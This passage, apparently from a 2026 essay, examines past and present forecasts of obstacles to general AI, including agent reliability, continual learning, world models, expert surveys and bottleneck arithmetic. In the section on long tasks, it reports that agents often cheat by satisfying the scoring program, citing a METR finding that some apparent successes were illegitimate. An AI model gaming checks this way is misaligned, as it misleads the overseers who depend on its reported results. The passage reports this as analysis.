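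One of its two methods extends METR's trend. The other, "benchmarks-and-gaps", starts by forecasting when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The forecasters then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. It would have to handle longer tasks and much larger codebases, work without tests or other outside feedback, manage several connected projects, learn the specialized skills of an AI company, and do it all cheaply and quickly. They also allowed time for gaps they hadn't thought of.

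The list is an unusually complete obstacle forecast because it names the obstacles, describes them in testable terms, and includes a caveat that some may be missing. The method gave median dates from 2027 to 2032, depending on the forecaster. One forecaster moved their median from 2028 to 2030 after considering what the model left out. Critics objected that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so they tend to find new gaps once the old ones close.

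In February 2026 the group graded its own scenario, estimating that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. On its blog, AI Futures, the group commented that this grade was perhaps unfairly harsh, because it depended partly on how much AI speeds up programmers, which is hard to measure. The group had come to think that the speedup in late 2025 was only about as large as it had previously believed the speedup in early 2025 to be. In a later update, it put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. These grades cover the overall pace, so they don't show which gaps have closed.

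The group has also moved away from the list in its revisions. It first corrected its original model, which made the expected dates somewhat later. In 2026 it proposed a simple method that needs no list and assumes that the speedup AI gives programmers over working unaided grows exponentially.

Still, the list describes the failures of late 2026 rather well, especially its items about large codebases and missing feedback.

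### How agents fail at long tasks now

By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In a November follow-up, the agents' success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, they finished 46 percent of the research tasks estimated to take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs a trained model.

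Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculated 80 percent time horizons of about 16 minutes for real tasks inside OpenAI and nine minutes for those inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and the *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of that difference comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's timings come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code may need far less time for the same task. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. But this is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, and METR has always warned that its tasks are neater than real work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score the work. Hong (2026),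 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Even these disappointing figures are higher than LeCun's formula predicts. If errors built up at a constant rate, an agent that completes 80 percent of 16-minute tasks would complete only about 8 percent of three-hour ones. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks in that range. As with GPT-5, the kind of task matters more than its length.

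AI agents now commonly fail at long tasks by cheating. Metavert cites a METR finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate. An agent that cheats keeps working towards a goal, which is to satisfy the scoring program. This is a different failure from losing track of the task after thousands of steps.

The ceiling LeCun predicted was a false obstacle. The leading models still generate one token at a time, and developers didn't have to replace them with the kind of model he thought necessary. Unreliability was a real obstacle, because a system that couldn't keep working for an hour was of little use for most professional work, however broad its knowledge. Reliability has improved quickly where a program can check the result, since agents can then find their own mistakes and reinforcement learning can reward correct results.

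The problem has shrunk more slowly on tasks where only people can judge the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

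## Learning on the job, the obstacle most often named today

METR measures how long its tasks take professionals who are new to the project. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out much of what makes an experienced employee valuable. After six months, an employee knows which client hates phone calls and why somebody wrote the strange line in the billing code. A language model may be no better at the same job after six months than on its first day, unless somebody has written down what happened in between.

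Continual learning means that a system improves lastingly from experience after it is deployed, without losing earlier skills. Researchers, company heads and forecasters now name its absence more often than any other obstacle to general AI, but nobody can yet tell whether they are right.

### Why a deployed model stops learning

A model learns when training changes its parameters, or weights. After training, the developer freezes them, and all customers use the same ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot can still seem to remember someone because the software saves facts from earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up when needed, without changing the model's parameters.

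Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because of a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number. When they then taught it to add two, it lost the ability to add one. Large language models have the same problem, and Transformer cites some evidence that larger ones forget more.

A network with two parameters shows how this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both parameters start at zero. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3.

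| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network can do both tasks, as the last row shows. But the second input is zero in task B, so training on B alone changes only w₁, and the examples in B give no sign that this has ruined performance on A. Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem, and developers do this when they update a model, but doing it after every conversation with every customer is much harder.

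Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Developers would have reasons to keep a model's parameters fixed even if researchers solved the problem of forgetting. A model that learned from every user would also learn from people trying to make it racist. Safety tests also apply to the version tested, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that those tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning after release.

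### The argument that this blocks general AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips for his show, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had started out imperfect too, but they noticed their own mistakes and worked out what the audience liked. He had no way to make the models improve like that.

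Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student plays once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become. Michael Polanyi made much the same point about driving. Machines learned to drive from examples, but that learning changed their parameters, which developers freeze.

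In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He expected a flawed early version to give plenty of warning. He also thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, a claim nobody can check because progress continued.

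Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also noted that an industry had grown up to sell AI companies practice environments, which teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If a system that learns like a person were close, he argued, teaching skills one at a time would make little sense. That is suggestive, but a company close to building such a system might still teach its models Excel, since it can sell that skill now.

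Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a longer list of gaps: continual learning, learning from a few examples, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" and gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade. This forecast is hard to test because it doesn't specify which of the gaps need a breakthrough and which will close through ordinary work.

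Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", takes a more radical view. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objects even to the term "continual learning", because "all learning is continual". He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. They argue that because the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, a system's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction. If they are right, training before release can never be enough. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

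Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The published evidence for that algorithm mostly concerns a different problem. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Continual backpropagation prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units. Keeping a network able to learn is necessary for continual learning, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will remember what it learned earlier.

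### Long contexts, written notes and frequent retraining

Other researchers think that existing methods will be enough. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, provide a useful way to state the disagreement. They describe a system's answer y to a question x as a draw from the probability distribution

p(y | z, x),

where z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system, z never changes. In a system that learns, each exchange updates z, which can include the current conversation, saved notes and the parameters. By this definition, today's chatbots already learn continually, because their conversations and notes change. Patel and Sutton doubt that this is enough while the parameters stay fixed.

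A conversation can hold a lot of information: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens at once, or roughly 25 novels. A colleague who talked nonstop for eight hours a day would produce about 11 million tokens in six months, but the remarks worth remembering would easily fit in that context. It can also include recordings of finished work, so the model isn't limited to what people put into words. Patel himself found that when he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions were good by about the fifth paragraph, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Models also tend to use very long contexts badly, and Pacchiardi and colleagues list this "context rot" among the ways a learning system can get worse.

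Notes last longer, but they leave things out. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, summarizes a long session to make room for more. Patel found that it often undid an improvement it had made with him earlier, because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

Retraining changes the parameters themselves. A cheap way to do it, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original table of parameters W alone and adds a correction:

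W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are long, thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters. With a thickness of 8, B and A have 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. A company could afford a separate correction for every customer. Transformer compares these corrections to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

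In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, said he expects developers to give models extra training every week, and eventually every day, partly on data from the models' own work. He gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI to speed up AI research before then.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting on the essay, disputed that human and AI learning differ in kind. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Current systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree and thought they were shrinking. He also thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI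 on most useful tasks. When agents failed at programming in mid-2025, he said, it was usually because they were confused, and six months on the job wouldn't have helped.

Later events support Greenblatt on that point. Time horizons have grown greatly since then, even though the models still don't learn on the job. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so they hardly test Patel's complaint.

People at Anthropic have been the most confident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in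 it. Anthropic sells language models, and Sutton has founded a company to build an alternative.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks the main thing missing is a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict what will happen next and what its own actions will cause. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build one. He told an audience at Davos that language models had succeeded "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam, but there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He couldn't imagine agents working unless they could predict the consequences of their actions.

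LeCun wants systems to learn this mainly from video. Predicting every pixel of the next frame is a poor way to do it, because most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and doesn't matter. His design instead turns each frame into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the next representation from the current one. Training reduces

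error = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖².

The network could reach zero error without learning anything by giving every frame the same representation, so much of the engineering goes into preventing this.

The approach has produced results. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. These tasks are far simpler than housework, but the model learned them with very little robot data.

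LeCun's stronger claim is that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. His record on such claims is poor, since he was wrong about the object on the table and about errors that add up. Agents based on language models now do days of programming, which is hard without some ability to predict what a change will break. Many leading models also learn from images and sometimes video, so his objection to training "on text only" no longer applies to them. His proposal is more convincing for robots, where scaling up text has helped least.

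### Three attempts to list what is missing

Patel, Hassabis, Sutton and LeCun each speak for themselves. Since 2025 three organizations have asked larger groups what is missing.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of 24 senior researchers and surveyed its wider community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered AI approaches in general, not just the language models named in the headline. The panel's list of missing abilities included long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

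The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them from universities and about a fifth of them students. Some of its most quoted results come from far fewer people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. For example, 61.8 percent thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, but only about 260 people answered the questions on reasoning. Four months after the report appeared, language models without any symbolic tools reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. That is early evidence against the prediction, although human reasoning involves more than solving olympiad problems.

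The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own list in October 2025. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, drew on interviews, a workshop and earlier research to identify eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most intellectual work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* groups the limitations under six headings and suggests what would count as progress:

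| Limitation | Examples of evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Winning an essay prize judged by people |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Messy environments | Success in field tests, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Fewer false statements and fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
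| Adaptability, including continual learning | Models that usefully change their own parameters outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | AI-written papers in leading journals |

The institute mostly interviewed people who expect scaling to be enough, whereas most of AAAI's respondents doubted it. Continual learning appears on both lists, and this agreement is more meaningful than agreement between two groups of skeptics would be. Even so, only some of the institute's experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning.

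The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a less direct question. Panelists first described AI's main limitations in their own words (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute condensed the answers into seven limitations, then asked what percentage of the panel's experts would call each one serious at the end of 2030. The table shows the median answers of 277 experts, from the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

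| Limitation | Expected share calling it serious in 2030 | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Robotics and physical embodiment | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalization | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

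These figures are guesses about what other experts will think, not probabilities that a problem will remain. The top item also combines continual learning with metacognition, which means knowing what you know. A system could be good at either one without the other. Many of the written comments were about models that "don't know what they don't know", so it is unclear how much of the 55 percent is due to continual learning.

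The top and bottom rows of the table show that most experts expected memory, but not learning, to be largely solved by 2030. They expected databases and longer contexts to provide the memory. This is close to Patel's view that keeping records of a job is different from getting better at it.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what would enable or block AGI by 2040. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and expected it around 2050 if that happens. This definition doesn't require robots, but it makes learning on the job important because the AI has to beat professionals who have had years to learn their jobs.

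The AAAI panel, the forecasting panel and Hassabis all list long-term memory. It is also part of the definition of AGI on which GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and chrhenning points out in *Continual Learning* that the team behind that definition found effectively no progress in storing long-term memories. Both panels also list physical interaction, which the UK institute left out because it asked only about intellectual work.

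Several items have already weakened. The UK institute expected AI to complete month-long software tasks by 2030 if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, and horizons have since doubled about twice as fast. The results of 2026 make it harder to call shallow reasoning a serious limitation. AI agents have also answered open research questions, which weakens the item about original insight, though people posed the questions.

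Physical work and tasks whose results are hard to check are the obstacles that have weakened least. The lack of continual learning has so far become less of an obstacle only if using notes and long contexts counts as continual learning.

### What happened in 2026

Memory is now a common product feature. Chatbots carry facts from one conversation to the next, and agents keep editable files of instructions and past results. Pacchiardi and colleagues class this as learning through storage and say it is already widely used, while methods that change a model's parameters after release are still being researched.

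Measuring how much these notes help is harder. The best-known tests, such as LongMemEval, mostly measure recall, so an assistant could get a perfect score without having become any better at its job. LongMemEval asks 500 questions about long chat histories, including some where the user's situation has changed and an older answer is out of date. When it came out in 2024, commercial assistants scored about 30 percent lower than when they could read the relevant conversations directly.

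Measuring whether an agent improves at a job would require testing it repeatedly as it gains experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that current practice can't do this, because evaluators test one version before release and assume it will stay the same. Copies that learn from different users will develop differently. The researchers propose running many copies through simulated histories to see how each develops, then trying to predict how a real one will. They found that existing tests of continual learning cover only particular domains. So learning on the job, the obstacle forecasters name most often, has no widely accepted score, unlike reasoning or long tasks.

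Methods that do change the parameters have worked on a small scale. In Self-Adapting Language Models, a 2025 project at MIT, a model reads a passage, writes study notes and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers. After training on its notes, the model correctly answered 47 percent of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But the model still showed catastrophic forgetting, doing worse on earlier passages as it studied more of them.

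Google has tried changing the design of the network. Its Titans system attaches a small memory network to a frozen model, and the memory updates its own parameters when something surprising happens. A later system, HOPE, has layers that change at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve the old. HOPE beat standard models of similar size on several benchmarks, but it has at most 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's, and Google didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still choose and prepare what these systems learn from, whereas an employee has to work out what is worth learning.

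Changing a model's parameters can also have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which a developer rewarded a model for having a "nerdy" personality, and the model began to mention goblins more often. That happened under the developer's supervision, but a model that retrained itself every night in thousands of offices could pick up many such habits before anybody noticed.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks premature. If the methods for changing a model's parameters are still at the research stage, only better use of notes and context could count as a "satisfying" solution, and Patel would probably not accept that.

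### What would settle the question

Patel's imaginary video editor suggests a test in which a company would give an AI agent a job for six months and regularly compare its work with that of a new human employee and a fresh copy of the same model. Without the fresh copy, an upgrade could be mistaken for learning, since developers release better models every few months. The test should cover many jobs, including some where the important knowledge is hard to write down.

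The lack of continual learning would not block general AI if agents with fixed parameters improved about as much as the people did, using only long contexts and their own notes. It also would not be an obstacle if models on their first day were so capable that they outperformed experienced professionals, despite the large advantage that experience gives. Greenblatt thinks this may happen in AI research.

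The obstacle would be real if agents stopped improving after a few weeks, however much context they had and however capable the model was, and then started improving again once someone found a way to update their parameters safely. If the nightly retraining Kokotajlo describes were enough, Patel would have been right about the obstacle, but Hassabis's breakthrough and Sutton's new kind of agent would have been unnecessary.

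Companies may never run such a test, because they could instead reorganize work so that no agent needs six months of experience. They could record every decision and divide jobs into pieces that a well-briefed newcomer can do, as many offices already do for temporary staff. This would make AI more useful without showing whether it can learn on the job.

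## Why the next obstacle is hard to see

It is too early to say whether the lack of continual learning blocks general AI, but there is enough evidence on the other six cases to compare them.

| Obstacle | Who named it | Test | What overcame it | What remained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, Lenat | Translation, Winograd schemas | Training on huge amounts of text | Reliability, understanding of physical surroundings | Right obstacle, wrong remedy |
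| Chess and Go | Simon and Newell, Hofstadter | Beating the best players | Fast search, then neural networks | Everything outside the game | Mistaken milestone |
| Work that people can't reduce to rules | Autor, Levy and Murnane; Frey and Osborne | Whether machines do the work | Learning from examples | Robot hands, rare events on the road, matters of taste | False obstacle for conversation, held for hands |
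| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Marcus, Chollet | ARC, olympiad problems | Reinforcement learning | Posing new questions, exploring unknown settings | Right obstacle, wrong remedy |
| Shortages of text, chips and power | Villalobos, Cotra, Sevilla | Whether progress slowed | Better filtering, synthetic data, better algorithms | Scarce memory chips and grid connections | False obstacle so far for text, undecided for the rest |
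| Errors over long tasks | LeCun | Time horizons | Agents that check and repair their work | Work that only people can judge, cheating | False obstacle |
| Learning on the job | Patel, Hassabis, Sutton | None widely accepted | Nothing yet, though notes and long contexts help | Lasting improvement from experience | Undecided |

The remedies forecasters proposed usually weren't the ones that worked. Nobody had to compile an encyclopedia of common sense, write down the rules of driving, or replace models that generate one token at a time. The main exception is the shortage of text, where Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to try synthetic data, and developers did. Each time developers overcame an obstacle, AI still lacked something else. In the later cases, this was mostly the ability to do messy work whose results are hard to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI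 timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

The cases differ most in whether the obstacle was real. Translation programs lacked common sense for about sixty years, despite serious attempts to supply it, whereas the ceiling LeCun predicted never held back progress. None of the verdicts is "missed obstacle", but only because every case starts from an obstacle that somebody named. The clearest missed obstacle appears in the column of what remained. The executives who promised driverless cars by about 2020 had not allowed for the number of rare events on the road.

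### One obstacle can hide another

In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that people discover the full size of some problems only by solving parts of them. A driverless car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown trash, and one that can't cope with trash won't drive enough miles to encounter many fire crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would confuse these cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

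Newman extended the argument in late 2024, in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*. People test AI on tasks it can already attempt, such as the bar exam, and don't think to test it on practicing law. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. It seems about to win everything, until somebody notices that it has never faced an opponent or had a teammate and can't react to either. One reader replied that some of Newman's examples had little to do with intelligence. An AI can't reminisce with your old friend, for instance, mainly because nobody has given it your letters and photographs.

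A small model shows how one weakness can hide another. Suppose that a system's performance at a job equals the lowest of the abilities the job requires, each scored from 0 to 1:

performance = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

The two systems below differ only in reliability. The last column multiplies the scores instead of taking the lowest. All the numbers are invented.

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reliability | Memory | Lowest | Product |
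|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| A with better reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| B with better reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

Suppose a system performs only as well as its weakest ability. Systems A and B both have reasoning at 0.2, but the next weakest ability is at 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. Both systems perform at 0.2, so an observer can infer only that their other abilities are at least 0.2. If reasoning improves to 0.9, A's performance rises to only 0.3, while B's rises to 0.8. A forecaster could therefore correctly identify reasoning as the bottleneck without knowing how much improving it would help.

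Multiplying the scores gives a different result. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this idea to explain why small differences in workers' skill can produce large differences in income. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out capital and the number of tasks, output in Kremer's model is proportional to

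q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where q is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when a worker does a task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. With ten tasks at 0.95 each, the product keeps about 60 percent of its value. This is the same arithmetic as LeCun's, and it also assumes that mistakes are independent.

When abilities multiply, the effect of reliability is no longer hidden, since B scores almost three times as high as A from the start. But reliability looks unimportant while reasoning is poor, because raising A's reliability from 0.3 to 0.8 then adds only 7 percentage points, compared with 32 once its reasoning is good. A's overall score also doesn't show which ability is weakest, because improving any of the four by 10 percent raises the score by 10 percent, although the weaker ones have more room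 to improve.

Economists have applied both ideas to automation. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because other parts of their work have not sped up. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb show that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, partly because workers can spend the time they save on the tasks they still do.

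Neither formula fits language models exactly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent, compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. If every job needed that ability, the two would be equally useless under either formula. But GPT-5 was much more capable, partly because many tasks, such as solving olympiad problems, don't require storing long-term memories.

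People also work around a system's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and their main example is feeding a model an entire codebase because it can't remember one. Kremer assumes in his model that such substitutes don't exist, so two mediocre chefs, for example, can't replace a good one. The workarounds make a system more useful but make it harder to see what it lacks.

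Continual learning fits the multiplying model better than the lowest-score model. Researchers had known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989, but it didn't matter much while nobody could trust a model with an hour's work. In August 2025, Newman noted in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said AGI would arrive when AI could learn continuously. Newman didn't know what was missing and had never heard Altman mention that gap before.

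This argument explains why lists of obstacles are incomplete, but not why the listed obstacles were so often overcome quickly. Newman concluded in 2023 that estimates based on current abilities would always tend to be too optimistic, but most recent errors have come from forecasts that were too pessimistic. The argument also applies less to chips, text and electricity, because people can measure the supply of each separately.

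Measuring abilities separately might help in the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems and a sample of people on ten mental faculties, then reporting a profile instead of one score. But the profile would mislead if, for example, a system could pass the reasoning test without much reasoning.

### Passing a test without the ability

Nobody can observe common sense directly, so people infer it from tests. This works only until somebody finds a way to pass them without common sense.

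Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems have the ability a test is meant to measure, and 90 of them pass. If only 1 percent of the other 900 pass, that adds 9 systems, and a system that passes has a 91 percent chance of having the ability. Then someone discovers a shortcut that lets half of the 900 pass, though the test and what a person needs to pass it haven't changed. Now 540 systems pass, and the chance that a passing system has the ability is 17 percent.

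Chess programs used a shortcut, searching millions of positions. Systems that solved the Winograd schemas also used a shortcut, at least those with extra training on pronouns. Newman gives the example of the Advanced Placement biology exam for high-school students. He thinks almost anyone in 2018 would have said that a high score required substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 apparently got one with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge.

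Shortcuts are a weaker explanation of what happened with reasoning. The models that solved olympiad problems went on to answer open research questions, so their scores did reflect a broader ability. The possibility of shortcuts is a reason to check what else a system can do after it passes a test, but it doesn't show that every system that passes used one.

Some abilities are hard to see because hardly anybody tests them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examined the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released three leading models of 2025. The researchers had a language model sort the benchmarks by the most demanding mental function each tested. Nearly all tested functions on which AI had already made some progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. Very few tested flexibility, self-reflection or lifelong learning. Developers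 improve what they measure, so a weakness in these areas can easily go unnoticed.

To show such a weakness, Mineault and colleagues asked three models to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but usually filled it with illegal positions, which they could have checked with standard chess software. When the researchers gave one of the models repeated feedback, it kept trying the same failing strategy. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces but would at least have tried the puzzles. The researchers expected newer models to stop making this mistake, and they may have, but few people would have thought to test for it.

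A rising score can also hide a weakness that isn't improving. The 50 percent time horizon grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. But Mineault and colleagues found that the shape of the curve relating success to task length had hardly changed. Their fits imply that on tasks ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon, models succeed about 4 percent of the time and people about 20 percent. The people tested probably varied in skill, which would also flatten their curve, so the true gap may be smaller.

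Mineault and colleagues propose to supply the missing abilities by training models on brain recordings and on people's descriptions of how they think. The record of past remedies gives reason to doubt that this will work. They suggest trying about 500 hours of data before collecting more.

### Expecting machines to work as people do

A person who plays excellent chess can also hold a conversation and find the way home. It is natural to assume that a machine with the same skill has the rest too, or soon will. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), described four fallacies that she thought made people overconfident about AI:

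- **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** People treat each impressive program as a step towards general AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
- **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** This is the assumption that Moravec's paradox contradicts. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging of domains, but Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine.
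- **Wishful mnemonics.** In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed them. He suggested "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still be convinced. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, since a machine that beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset may not comprehend what it reads.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from them.

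The continuum fallacy fits the chess case almost perfectly. The fallacy about easy and hard things fits the economists' lists and goes back to the beginning of the field. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Dartmouth organizers were confident partly because computers could already do mathematics that only highly skilled people could do. Nobody then had much reason to think parsing an English sentence would be harder.

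In 2016, experts were still misjudging which tasks would be harder to automate. AI researchers surveyed that year expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, several years before one could write simple sorting programs in Python. According to Asterisk, machines were writing such programs by 2021, but none had yet met the standard for laundry.

That example also shows a limit of Mitchell's argument. She was explaining why people expect too much of AI, but people who assume that machines must work like humans can just as easily expect too little. Anyone who thought a program would need human understanding to write code would have been surprised when programs wrote it without that understanding.

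The fallacy about the brain has the least support in the table. Bodies may well explain why robots lag, but language models have learned to translate, prove theorems and do days of programming without a body. Mitchell also thought giving machines common sense would require the basic knowledge infants have about space, time and objects, and recommended learning from how children develop. So far, developers have made language models far more general without taking that approach.

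### Mistaking the limits of a method for the limits of an approach

Some forecasters assessed existing machines correctly but misjudged what those machines could become. The clearest example involves a mathematical proof.

The perceptron, an early neural network from the 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold θ. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should say yes when exactly one of them is 1. It then needs

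w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ.

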